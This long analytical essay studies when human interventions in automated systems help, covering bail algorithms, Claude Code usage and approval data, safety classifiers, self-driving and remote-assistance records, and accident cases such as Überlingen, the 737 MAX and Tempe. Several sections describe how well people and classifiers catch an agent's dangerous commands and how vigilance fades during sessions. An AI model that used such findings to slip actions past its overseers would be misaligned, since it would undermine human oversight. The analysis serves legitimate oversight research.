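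Having more information wasn't enough, since the better and weaker judges received the same kind of file and parts of it misled the weaker ones. Effort may matter too. Among established products, the merchants' forecast changes raised profits on high-margin items but not on low-margin ones, although there is no obvious reason why they would know less about those. A narrower explanation works better, namely that an override is likely to help when the person knows something relevant that the system doesn't, recognises that it is relevant, and responds to it consistently.

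People also overrule algorithms for reasons unrelated to information. Albright studied judges' bail decisions, some made with an algorithmic recommendation and some without. In borderline cases, recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%, perhaps because judges who follow a recommendation are less exposed to blame if the defendant reoffends. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

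Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. An organisation that wants people to use their own knowledge therefore has to consider whom it will blame when an override goes wrong.

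Even if most overrides do harm, it may be worth keeping the power to make them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that algorithms set to track competitors' prices once priced a textbook at $23 million. Another fault priced thousands of products at £0.01, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at those prices would have known they were wrong. A study of a few months of ordinary decisions may include no such failure, and the average effect of overrides it measures will then understate the value of having someone who can step in.

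### Aims that the outcomes leave out

The best objection to these findings is that the people who overruled the algorithms may have had goals the researchers didn't measure. A manager may hire someone with a low test score to give them a second chance. A judge may release a mother because her children have nobody else to look after them. If the worker soon leaves or the mother misses a court date, the researchers count the decision as a mistake, though the manager or judge might make the same decision again.

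Angelova and colleagues addressed this objection. The law in the city they studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the researchers compared judges with the algorithm at equal release rates, so a judge didn't score badly just for being lenient. They also tested whether the weaker judges were pursuing some other aim. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in each group.

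They also measured fairness by comparing how often judges released white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so concern for racial fairness is unlikely to explain why the others did badly.

Mercy is harder to rule out. A judge might have released some defendants because they had young children or a job to lose, even though the law didn't allow it, and the tests didn't separate these defendants from the others. But mercy wouldn't easily explain why the weaker judges detained more people after an unrelated violent crime.

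The objection is stronger where the law or the employer allows several aims. Judges may consider more than the risk of reoffending when they sentence someone, and Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing. In child welfare, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the risk score is one consideration alongside what the caller said, recent investigations and the resources available. A worker who trusts the score completely may still have a good reason not to act on it. If she records that reason when she decides, a reviewer can judge the override by what she was trying to achieve.

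## Usage records of coding agents and self-driving cars

The bail study drew on about 38,000 court cases. Companies that run coding agents and self-driving cars can record interventions on a far larger scale, because their software can log every time a person stops it, corrects it or answers its questions. The published figures show how people supervise machines in everyday work, but rarely include outcomes that would show whether the person was right to step in.

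### From approving each step to watching

Claude Code is a program made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code for its user. In early 2026 its default settings required the user to approve each action in advance. She could instead switch on full auto-approve and let it work without asking, and either way she could interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how both habits vary with experience:

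| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

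Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. In its view, new users seldom need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the styles of supervision that Guo and colleagues saw over 20 laboratory tasks may change over hundreds of sessions.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These interventions probably include other kinds of human input besides interruptions. Anthropic later found that a typical customer session has about four turns, and interrupting 9% of them would produce only about 0.4 interruptions per session. Staff sessions would have to be many times longer for interruptions alone to account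 for the staff figure. The fall among staff therefore doesn't contradict the rise in interruptions among customers, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's explanation of that rise either.

### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were these:

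| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | She had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | She wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
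| To get approval for an action | 11% | She changed the requirements | 5% |

The agent asks more often on harder tasks, which suggests that it can sometimes tell when it is likely to be wrong. Anthropic concedes that the agent may still ask at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, as the models in *Human Interventions as Labels* did on most unambiguous requests. The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of errors. In at least 19% of the cases in the right-hand column, users interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds.

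### Other explanations for the same figures

The average auto-approve rate may rise with experience because cautious users leave, even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose three-quarters of new users are cautious and auto-approve 10% of their sessions, while the rest auto-approve 50%. The average is 20%. If cautious users leave until they make up only a quarter of the group, the average rises to 40%. That would require about nine in ten cautious users to leave while all the others stayed, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the most experienced users were certainly unusual. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

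Longer turns could explain the rise in interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that the agent took about 12 actions in response to a request from an expert in the task, compared with 5 for a novice. Someone who interrupts after one action in a hundred will interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and 11% of 12-action turns, even if she watches both equally closely. Expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but experienced users may well give the agent longer jobs too.

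Their tasks may also be harder, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people interrupt more on complex tasks. The later study supports this indirectly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session's work rose by 27%. These figures cover all users, so they don't show whether the work changed with experience.

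Everyone starts with step-by-step approval by default, so some of the shift may just be people finding the setting they would have preferred from the beginning. New users may also be stepping in by refusing approval prompts, which the interruption rate seems to leave out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refuse 3% of these prompts. At that rate, a user who sees three prompts in a turn will refuse at least one in about 9% of turns. New users may therefore have been stepping in as often as experienced ones, but by refusing prompts instead of interrupting.

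A study that followed the same people from their first session, on similar tasks and with the same settings, would help separate these explanations. Until someone runs one, Anthropic's interpretation is plausible but unproven.

### What Anthropic did not score

In the February study, Anthropic was measuring its own product. Its researchers did not judge whether the agent had been about to make a mistake when a user interrupted, whether the user's correction improved the code, or how many mistakes went by in turns without an interruption. For privacy reasons, they could not read the underlying conversations, so they relied on Claude's classifications. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but when a turn ends without one, the log doesn't show whether the user watched and approved or was away.

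In a later experiment, Anthropic tested how well people review commands. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that judges each proposed action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

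The test measures recall directly because Anthropic planted the commands and so knew the right answer. It doesn't measure precision, because Anthropic gives no figure for how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them less careful.

Everyday approval rates are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. As with dismissed hospital alerts, the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the actions are probably safe.

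In its February study, Anthropic had argued against laws requiring people to approve every action. The experiment gives that advice some support, though the advice also suits the company's commercial interests. But the experiment compared step-by-step approval with a classifier, not with an experienced user who watches and interrupts, so it doesn't show that watching and interrupting works.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anyone who repeated the February study now would find that many beginners no longer approve each step, because the default has changed rather than because they have gained experience.

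### What a disengagement report counts

Self-driving cars have a longer history of public records. California used to require companies testing them to report each disengagement. The *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. The DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* gives a total of more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025, excluding simulation and any service running under a deployment permit. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, drives more than 4 million miles a week without a driver across its US cities, so the reports exclude much of the driving that the public encounters.

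Miles per disengagement, the miles driven divided by the number of disengagements, depends heavily on where the car drives as well as how well it drives. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in a city and every 10,000 miles on a motorway. If it does 90% of its testing in the city, it will average about 1,100 miles per disengagement. If it does 90% on motorways, it will average about 5,300. The company can therefore raise its figure almost fivefold with the same car by moving most of its testing from the city to motorways.

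The number of miles per takeover also depends on what the company counts as a takeover. If safety drivers take over 20 times in 100,000 miles, the figure is 5,000 miles. If the company classes 16 of those as ordinary changes to manual driving and leaves them out, the figure rises to 25,000. Companies can also raise the figure by telling drivers to wait before taking over. A driver who takes over on a 10% chance of a collision is probably right to do so, but every takeover lowers the figure. A takeover that comes too late, as in the fatal crash of a test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, would count the same as one that prevented a collision.

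The department says it dropped the requirement because disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under rules approved on 28 April 2026, companies must report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, and the rules expand collision reporting. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Some provisions take effect in stages.

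Reporting hard braking and immobilised cars is an improvement, because these are events on the road and a company can't reduce them by telling its drivers to wait before taking over. But the new takeover count, a narrower measure that companies asked for, depends on what they classify as a failure. If a car with no fault in its equipment misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver brakes in time, it is debatable whether the system has "failed". The new reports may therefore leave out some useful takeovers, which the old ones included but mixed with needless ones.

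### When the car asks for help

A driverless car has no safety driver to take over, so companies use remote assistance. When the car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question or a proposed route to an operator in an operations centre. The operator looks through the car's cameras and answers the question, approves the route or suggests another. The onboard system then decides whether and how to act on the advice. In remote driving, by contrast, the operator steers and brakes the car.

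The team member doing the task therefore asks for the intervention and can still refuse it. Waymo's assistants work from a common pool rather than watching particular cars in case something goes wrong. An available assistant certified for that type of question answers it and then returns to the pool.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their systems work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out what they disclosed, and the companies' letters add some detail:

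| Company | Delay on the connection, one way | Can remote staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | No |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds to US centres, 250 to centres abroad | It can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but has done so only in training |
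| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |

None of the seven companies would say how often its cars receive help. Aurora (2026) replied only that the frequency "varies". Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but the total can't be calculated from these shares. Waymo wrote that requests per mile have fallen and that the car resolves the vast majority of them itself before anyone answers. If so, the number of requests would overstate how much the cars depend on people. Markey also asked how often human input changed the car's plan, which would have been more informative, but none of the companies answered.

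Staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on the number of requests per trip. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so it has at most about 106 seconds of assistants' time per trip. If each request took 30 seconds, assistants could handle three or four per trip. The true number could be far lower, because assistants also spend time waiting and the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

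Markey's report treats connection delay as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the connection delay and the time the assistant needs to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds". That would be far too slow to prevent a collision, so the car has to be able to brake and swerve by itself. Once the car has stopped, the quality of the assistant's answer matters more than a tenth of a second of delay.

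### A wrong answer about a school bus

The companies also told Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin, Texas, that casts doubt on this. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

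The car's first decision was correct, but it abandoned it on the intervener's incorrect advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of self-reliance. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, since the car and the bus were both standing still, but the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

The case also shows what evidence is needed to score an intervention. Investigators knew what the car had done first, what question it sent, what the assistant replied and what the car did next. The bus's cameras provided independent evidence of the right answer. But one error doesn't reveal the error rate. If Waymo's assistants answer a million questions a year, they would still get a thousand wrong at 99.9% accuracy.

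The companies probably know more about the quality of their remote assistance than they publish. Waymo says in its letter that it logs every interaction and measures assistants by "correctness and handling time". Tesla audits a random selection of help requests to check whether its staff took the right action, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. None of them has released the results. An outside firm's 2025 audit of Waymo's programme covered training, safety processes and whether the work met an industry definition of remote assistance, but not how often the advice was right. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would include reporting requirements.

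### What a log would need to record

Coding agents and driverless cars already produce most of the raw material for judging interventions. The following fields would make the quality of those interventions measurable:

| Field | For a coding agent | For a self-driving car | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the acting member was about to do | The proposed command or edit | The planned path, and the car's own best answer to its question | Comparing the two members' choices |
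| The reason, given at the time | An error, a preference, a delay or a change of mind | A fault, a precaution or a passenger's request | Separating corrections from other interruptions |
| The situation at that moment | A copy of the files and the conversation | The sensor recording | Replaying events without the intervention |
| What followed | Test results, and whether anyone later undid the change | Hard braking, a blocked lane or a police notice | Linking each intervention to an outcome |
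| The conditions | Approval setting, difficulty, and a code that identifies the same user over time | Road type, weather and speed | Comparing similar cases |
| An independent verdict on a random sample | Turns with and without an interruption | Takeovers, answered requests, and driving in which nobody stepped in | Estimating precision and recall |

Anthropic counts a session as a verified success only if there is firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes that match the task. By that standard, about 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. But a grade for a whole session can't show whether a particular interruption helped, and Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone later used the code.

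The most important field is an independent reviewer's verdict on whether the user should have stepped in, and it also takes the most work to collect. Suppose a user interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, and reviewers judge that 60 of those interruptions were warranted. Her precision is 67%. The reviewers also check a random 91 of the 910 turns she left alone and find two mistakes she should have stopped. That suggests she missed about 20 in all, for a recall of about 75%. But because the estimate rests on only two mistakes, she could plausibly have missed anywhere from 2 to 70, which would put her recall between 46% and 97%. Companies with millions of turns can review a much larger sample if users consent to having their work read.

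For remote assistance, a company could show a random sample of recorded requests to a second assistant who hasn't seen the first answer. Reviewers could then examine the requests on which the two disagree, though two people with the same poor view of a bus may make the same mistake. To catch shared mistakes, reviewers need evidence that neither assistant had, such as footage from the bus or sensor data the car recorded a few seconds later.

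## Accident investigations: overrides that failed, came too late or saved the aircraft

Accident investigators collect much of the evidence missing from company logs. They can often use flight recorders, voice recordings, radar tracks and interviews to establish to the second what each team member did and could have known.

### Two instructions for one crew

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying north and a Tupolev Tu-154 flying west approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Boeing carried two pilots, and the Tupolev carried nine crew and 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The two aircraft collided near Überlingen, and everyone on board died.

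Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that locates other aircraft by querying their transponders. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate, so that when one crew gets "climb" the other gets "descend". The German accident bureau BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute:

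| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning | Has not yet mentioned the conflict to either crew |
| 43 | Flies level | The instructor in command orders a descent | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | Advisory to descend, which the captain follows | Advisory to climb, just as the descent begins | Finishes his instruction |
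| 33 | Descends | Co-pilot: "It says climb." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." | |
| 29 | Descends | Acknowledges the order and keeps descending | Repeats the order, then gives the Boeing's position wrongly |
| 22 | Advisory to descend faster | Descends | |
| 13 | Reports "TCAS descent" by radio | Descends | Misses the report while dealing with an Airbus |
| 8 | Descends | Advisory to climb faster, which the co-pilot repeats aloud | |
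| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Zurich controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich without getting through. The rules also required him to coordinate with Zurich before addressing aircraft outside his own area.

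The Zurich controller didn't know that TCAS had issued advisories, because the equipment did not send them to the ground. His radar was also slow to refresh, so it showed the Boeing's descent only eight seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start descending, considered the problem solved and gone back to the Airbus.

The Tupolev crew had a TCAS advisory to climb and a controller's order to descend. BFU suggests that the instructor trusted controllers more than TCAS and may not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. The pilot flying seems to have hesitated. He pulled back on the controls six seconds after the advisory, but the controller repeated the order a second later, and the pilot pushed forward again.

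### Why half-obedience was fatal

Either instruction alone would have prevented the collision. According to BFU, the controller's order was late but would still have worked if TCAS had not reacted. A Swiss dissent in the report's appendices (*Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*) cites a simulation in which the TCAS advisories kept the aircraft safely apart when both crews followed them.

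An aircraft that follows an advisory at the standard 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds climbs or descends about 750 feet. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet.

| | Boeing follows its advisory and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows its advisory and climbs | About 1,500 feet apart | About 750 feet apart |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Collision | About 1,100 feet apart |

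Only one of the four combinations is fatal, and in it the crews obey different authorities. TCAS can reverse its advisories if a crew does the opposite of what it advised, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. These two aircraft stayed at nearly the same altitude as they descended, so they never met that condition.

The written rules didn't settle who had authority. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The maker's guide called TCAS a "backup", which a pilot could take to mean the controller came first. International rules left the choice to the pilot's judgement.

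Three months after the accident, BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an article on a website for pilots, confirms that ICAO has since given advisories priority over controllers' instructions. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

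It makes sense for the rule to favour TCAS, which updates its calculations every second and coordinates both aircraft, while the controller may be looking at an old picture. But much of the rule's benefit comes from each crew expecting the other to follow it. Russia argued in its dissent that the Boeing crew could have avoided the collision, because they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. That is true in principle, but if crews changed their response whenever they overheard something, neither could rely on what the other would do.

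Crews don't always follow a rule. Squawk7777 (2013), a contributor to a pilots' forum, quotes a news summary of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision close to Bern in June 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft passed within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### An override that kept coming back

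In the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It did this when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, which can lead to a stall. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* gives the death toll as 189.

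The sequence began before the flight, when a repair firm miscalibrated the sensor. Malaysiakini reports strong indications that Lion Air's maintenance staff did not test it when they installed it. The aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight, but that crew's defect report was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the sensor was MCAS's only source of data, and the system was "undisclosed". The pilots therefore had formal authority over the aircraft but had not heard of a system on board that could intervene in their flying.

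On the fatal flight, MCAS pushed the nose down for several seconds at a time. The captain countered it with the trim switch on his control column. MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch, and this cycle repeated more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Several things made MCAS hard to counter. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that safeguard for MCAS because the system had to work while a pilot was pulling back. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and other alerts that competed for the crew's attention. Two switches would have cut power to the tail's electric motor, but to think of using them, the pilots had to recognise a known fault, a runaway motor, even though the motor kept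 stopping and starting.

Knowing about MCAS did not always enable a crew to override it either. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, less than five months after the Lion Air crash. Its crew did use the cutout switches, according to the preliminary Ethiopian findings. But at high speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel that adjusts the tail against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

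The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators named design errors and missing information for crews among several causes. Boeing announced changes in 2019 that reduced the system's authority in different ways:

| | Before | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to act | One sensor | Two sensors that agree |
| Response to a false reading | Repeated activation | One activation at most |
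| Strength | Enough to overpower the pilots over several activations | Limited, so that the control column can always override it |

The US regulator approved the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. Suppose each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. A system that relies on one sensor will misfire that often. If the sensors fail independently, both will be wrong on only one flight in 10 billion, though a common cause such as a maintenance error could make this far more likely. The drawback is that MCAS stays inactive if one sensor fails when the system is needed. This trade-off is probably worthwhile, because pilots can usually recover from a nose that is too high, but two crews could not recover from MCAS.

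The limit of one activation corrects a separate fault in the original software, which kept activating regardless of the captain's earlier corrections. As in the off-switch game, those roughly 20 corrections were strong evidence that the machine was wrong.

### Five seconds in Tempe

Uber was testing a modified Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 when it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US safety board that later investigated the Austin school-bus incident, compared the car's data with video of the driver:

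| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
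| 1.5 | Finds an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises a coming collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The driver had the authority to intervene and was responsible for emergencies, but the car did not warn her until it was too late for her to act. The one-second pause was meant to let her take over or let the system confirm the danger. During that second, she was relying on the car, and the chance to correct the problem was disappearing while the system waited for better information.

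An attentive driver would have had enough time to stop. The pedestrian was about 350 feet away when the car detected her. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, a driver who noticed her just under three seconds before impact and took 1.5 seconds to react could have stopped before reaching her.

The limits on the car's braking may have mattered more than the pause. Uber had capped automatic braking at about 0.71 g and limited how quickly it could build up, so reaching the cap took 1.4 seconds. Even if the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have slowed only to about 35 mph under those limits. Braking at 0.92 g, it would have needed about 68 feet to stop, and it had roughly 73 feet left. Brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but probably at no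 more than half the speed.

Volvo's factory system could have braked harder, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference. When a British laboratory later recreated the situation with a dummy, a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The driver had been streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the decline in attention that sets in when a machine usually works. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company had removed the second operator from each car and rarely checked the video it had of its drivers. People reviewing a coding agent's commands also became less likely to refuse a dangerous one as a session went on, even though they had to respond to each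 prompt, whereas a safety driver may have nothing to do for an hour.

After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and changed the frequency of its own radar to prevent interference. It phased out the pause and let its system brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The software also began to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber put a second operator back in the car and monitored drivers' attention in real time. These changes make the team less dependent on one person staying alert, which is a more realistic approach than telling the operator to concentrate.

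### When the person outside the car is wrong

In the Austin school-bus incident of January 2026, the roles were the reverse of those in Tempe. A Waymo car had stopped correctly, and a remote assistant's wrong answer set it moving again. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars, after US regulators opened an inquiry into its cars passing school buses. According to the NTSB, four other vehicles drove past the bus after the car stopped and before the assistant answered. This might have made the scene look less like a school stop.

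A better assistant would help, but the car could also give the answer less weight. Suppose passing a bus while children are boarding is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for it needlessly. The car should then move only if the chance that children are boarding is below about 0.1%. If its cameras still detect flashing lights and extended stop arms, one person's "No" may not lower the chance that far. The car could ask a second assistant or wait until the stop arms fold away.

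In other recent investigations, remote staff played a less decisive part. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB says that after the collision a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Federal investigators are also examining another Waymo car that passed a loading school bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

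### Taking control at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from hard turns. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, developed with NASA and Lockheed Martin. It takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

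The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It intervenes when the path would no longer clear the ground by a set margin. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 800 feet per second, and has to roll for a second before it can pull up. It loses 400 feet during the roll and about 670 during the pull. With a margin of 100 feet, the recovery must begin about 1,170 feet above the ground. A pilot who would normally have pulled up at 2,000 feet therefore has about two more seconds to act before the system intervenes.

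Waiting this long is sensible because the recovery works almost equally well until the last possible moment, when the chance of success collapses. Meanwhile, evidence grows that the pilot is unconscious or unaware of the ground, since otherwise the pilot would already have pulled up. In Tempe, by contrast, the car's chance of avoiding the pedestrian fell throughout the pause.

The designers required the system, in strict order of priority, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a needless pull-up could be dangerous in a low-level formation or in combat. Pilots might also switch the system off, as truck drivers do with brake assistants that annoy them. Test crews therefore flew low over mountains to look for needless activations, and a pilot can override the recovery. The designers accepted that the system would sometimes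 fail to prevent a crash, for example when its terrain map is wrong.

In 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 in Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His instructor, in another aircraft, told him over the radio to recover, but he couldn't respond. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft out of its dive, and he regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft.

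These saves are unusually convincing because the system acts so late that there is little doubt the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. But outsiders can't work out what share of its activations were needed unless the Air Force also publishes the number of needless ones.

### The interventions that nobody investigates

Most successful interventions leave much less of a record than an F-16 recovery. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew dealt with the same malfunctioning system and landed safely. The defect entry they made afterwards was incomplete. A full investigation of that flight might have saved the 189 people who died in the crash, but there had been no accident to prompt one.

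Accident reports therefore can't show how often an intervention works. Suppose crews receive conflicting instructions 1,000 times. They follow TCAS in 900 cases and the controller in 100, and each choice leads to one accident. Investigators will write one report about each accident, so the two choices will look equally dangerous. But the accident rate is one in 900 for crews that follow TCAS and one in 100 for crews that follow the controller.

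Investigators also know the outcome, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about the causes and how much weight each deserves. Switzerland wanted BFU to add to the causes of the Überlingen accident that the Tupolev descended through the level the controller had assigned. The collision occurred 110 feet below that level. Bahrain wanted more emphasis on the failings of the Swiss air traffic service, and Russia wanted more on the wrong information the controller gave about the Boeing's position.

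Case reports are much better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. A single well-documented accident is enough to prove that two systems that each work properly can be fatal in combination, or that an alert can come too late to use. To learn how common such failures are, researchers also need records of uneventful flights, or simulators that can repeat the same emergency many times.

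### Overruling a colleague

The Tupolev's co-pilot was right and spoke up more than once, but the BFU found that his remarks were not assertive enough to make the instructor reconsider. He had no official function on that flight and sat behind the commander, without controls. Only the instructor and the commander had been trained in crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and question one another.

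Airlines now teach crew members to escalate, commonly in four steps. They ask a question, state the concern, tell the captain what to do, and then take control. The co-pilot did not go far beyond the first two steps. "It says climb" is an observation, which a busy captain can answer and dismiss. "Climb now, the other aircraft is descending" would have been harder to dismiss, but he could have said it only if he knew how the advisories worked. He could not have taken control from his seat.

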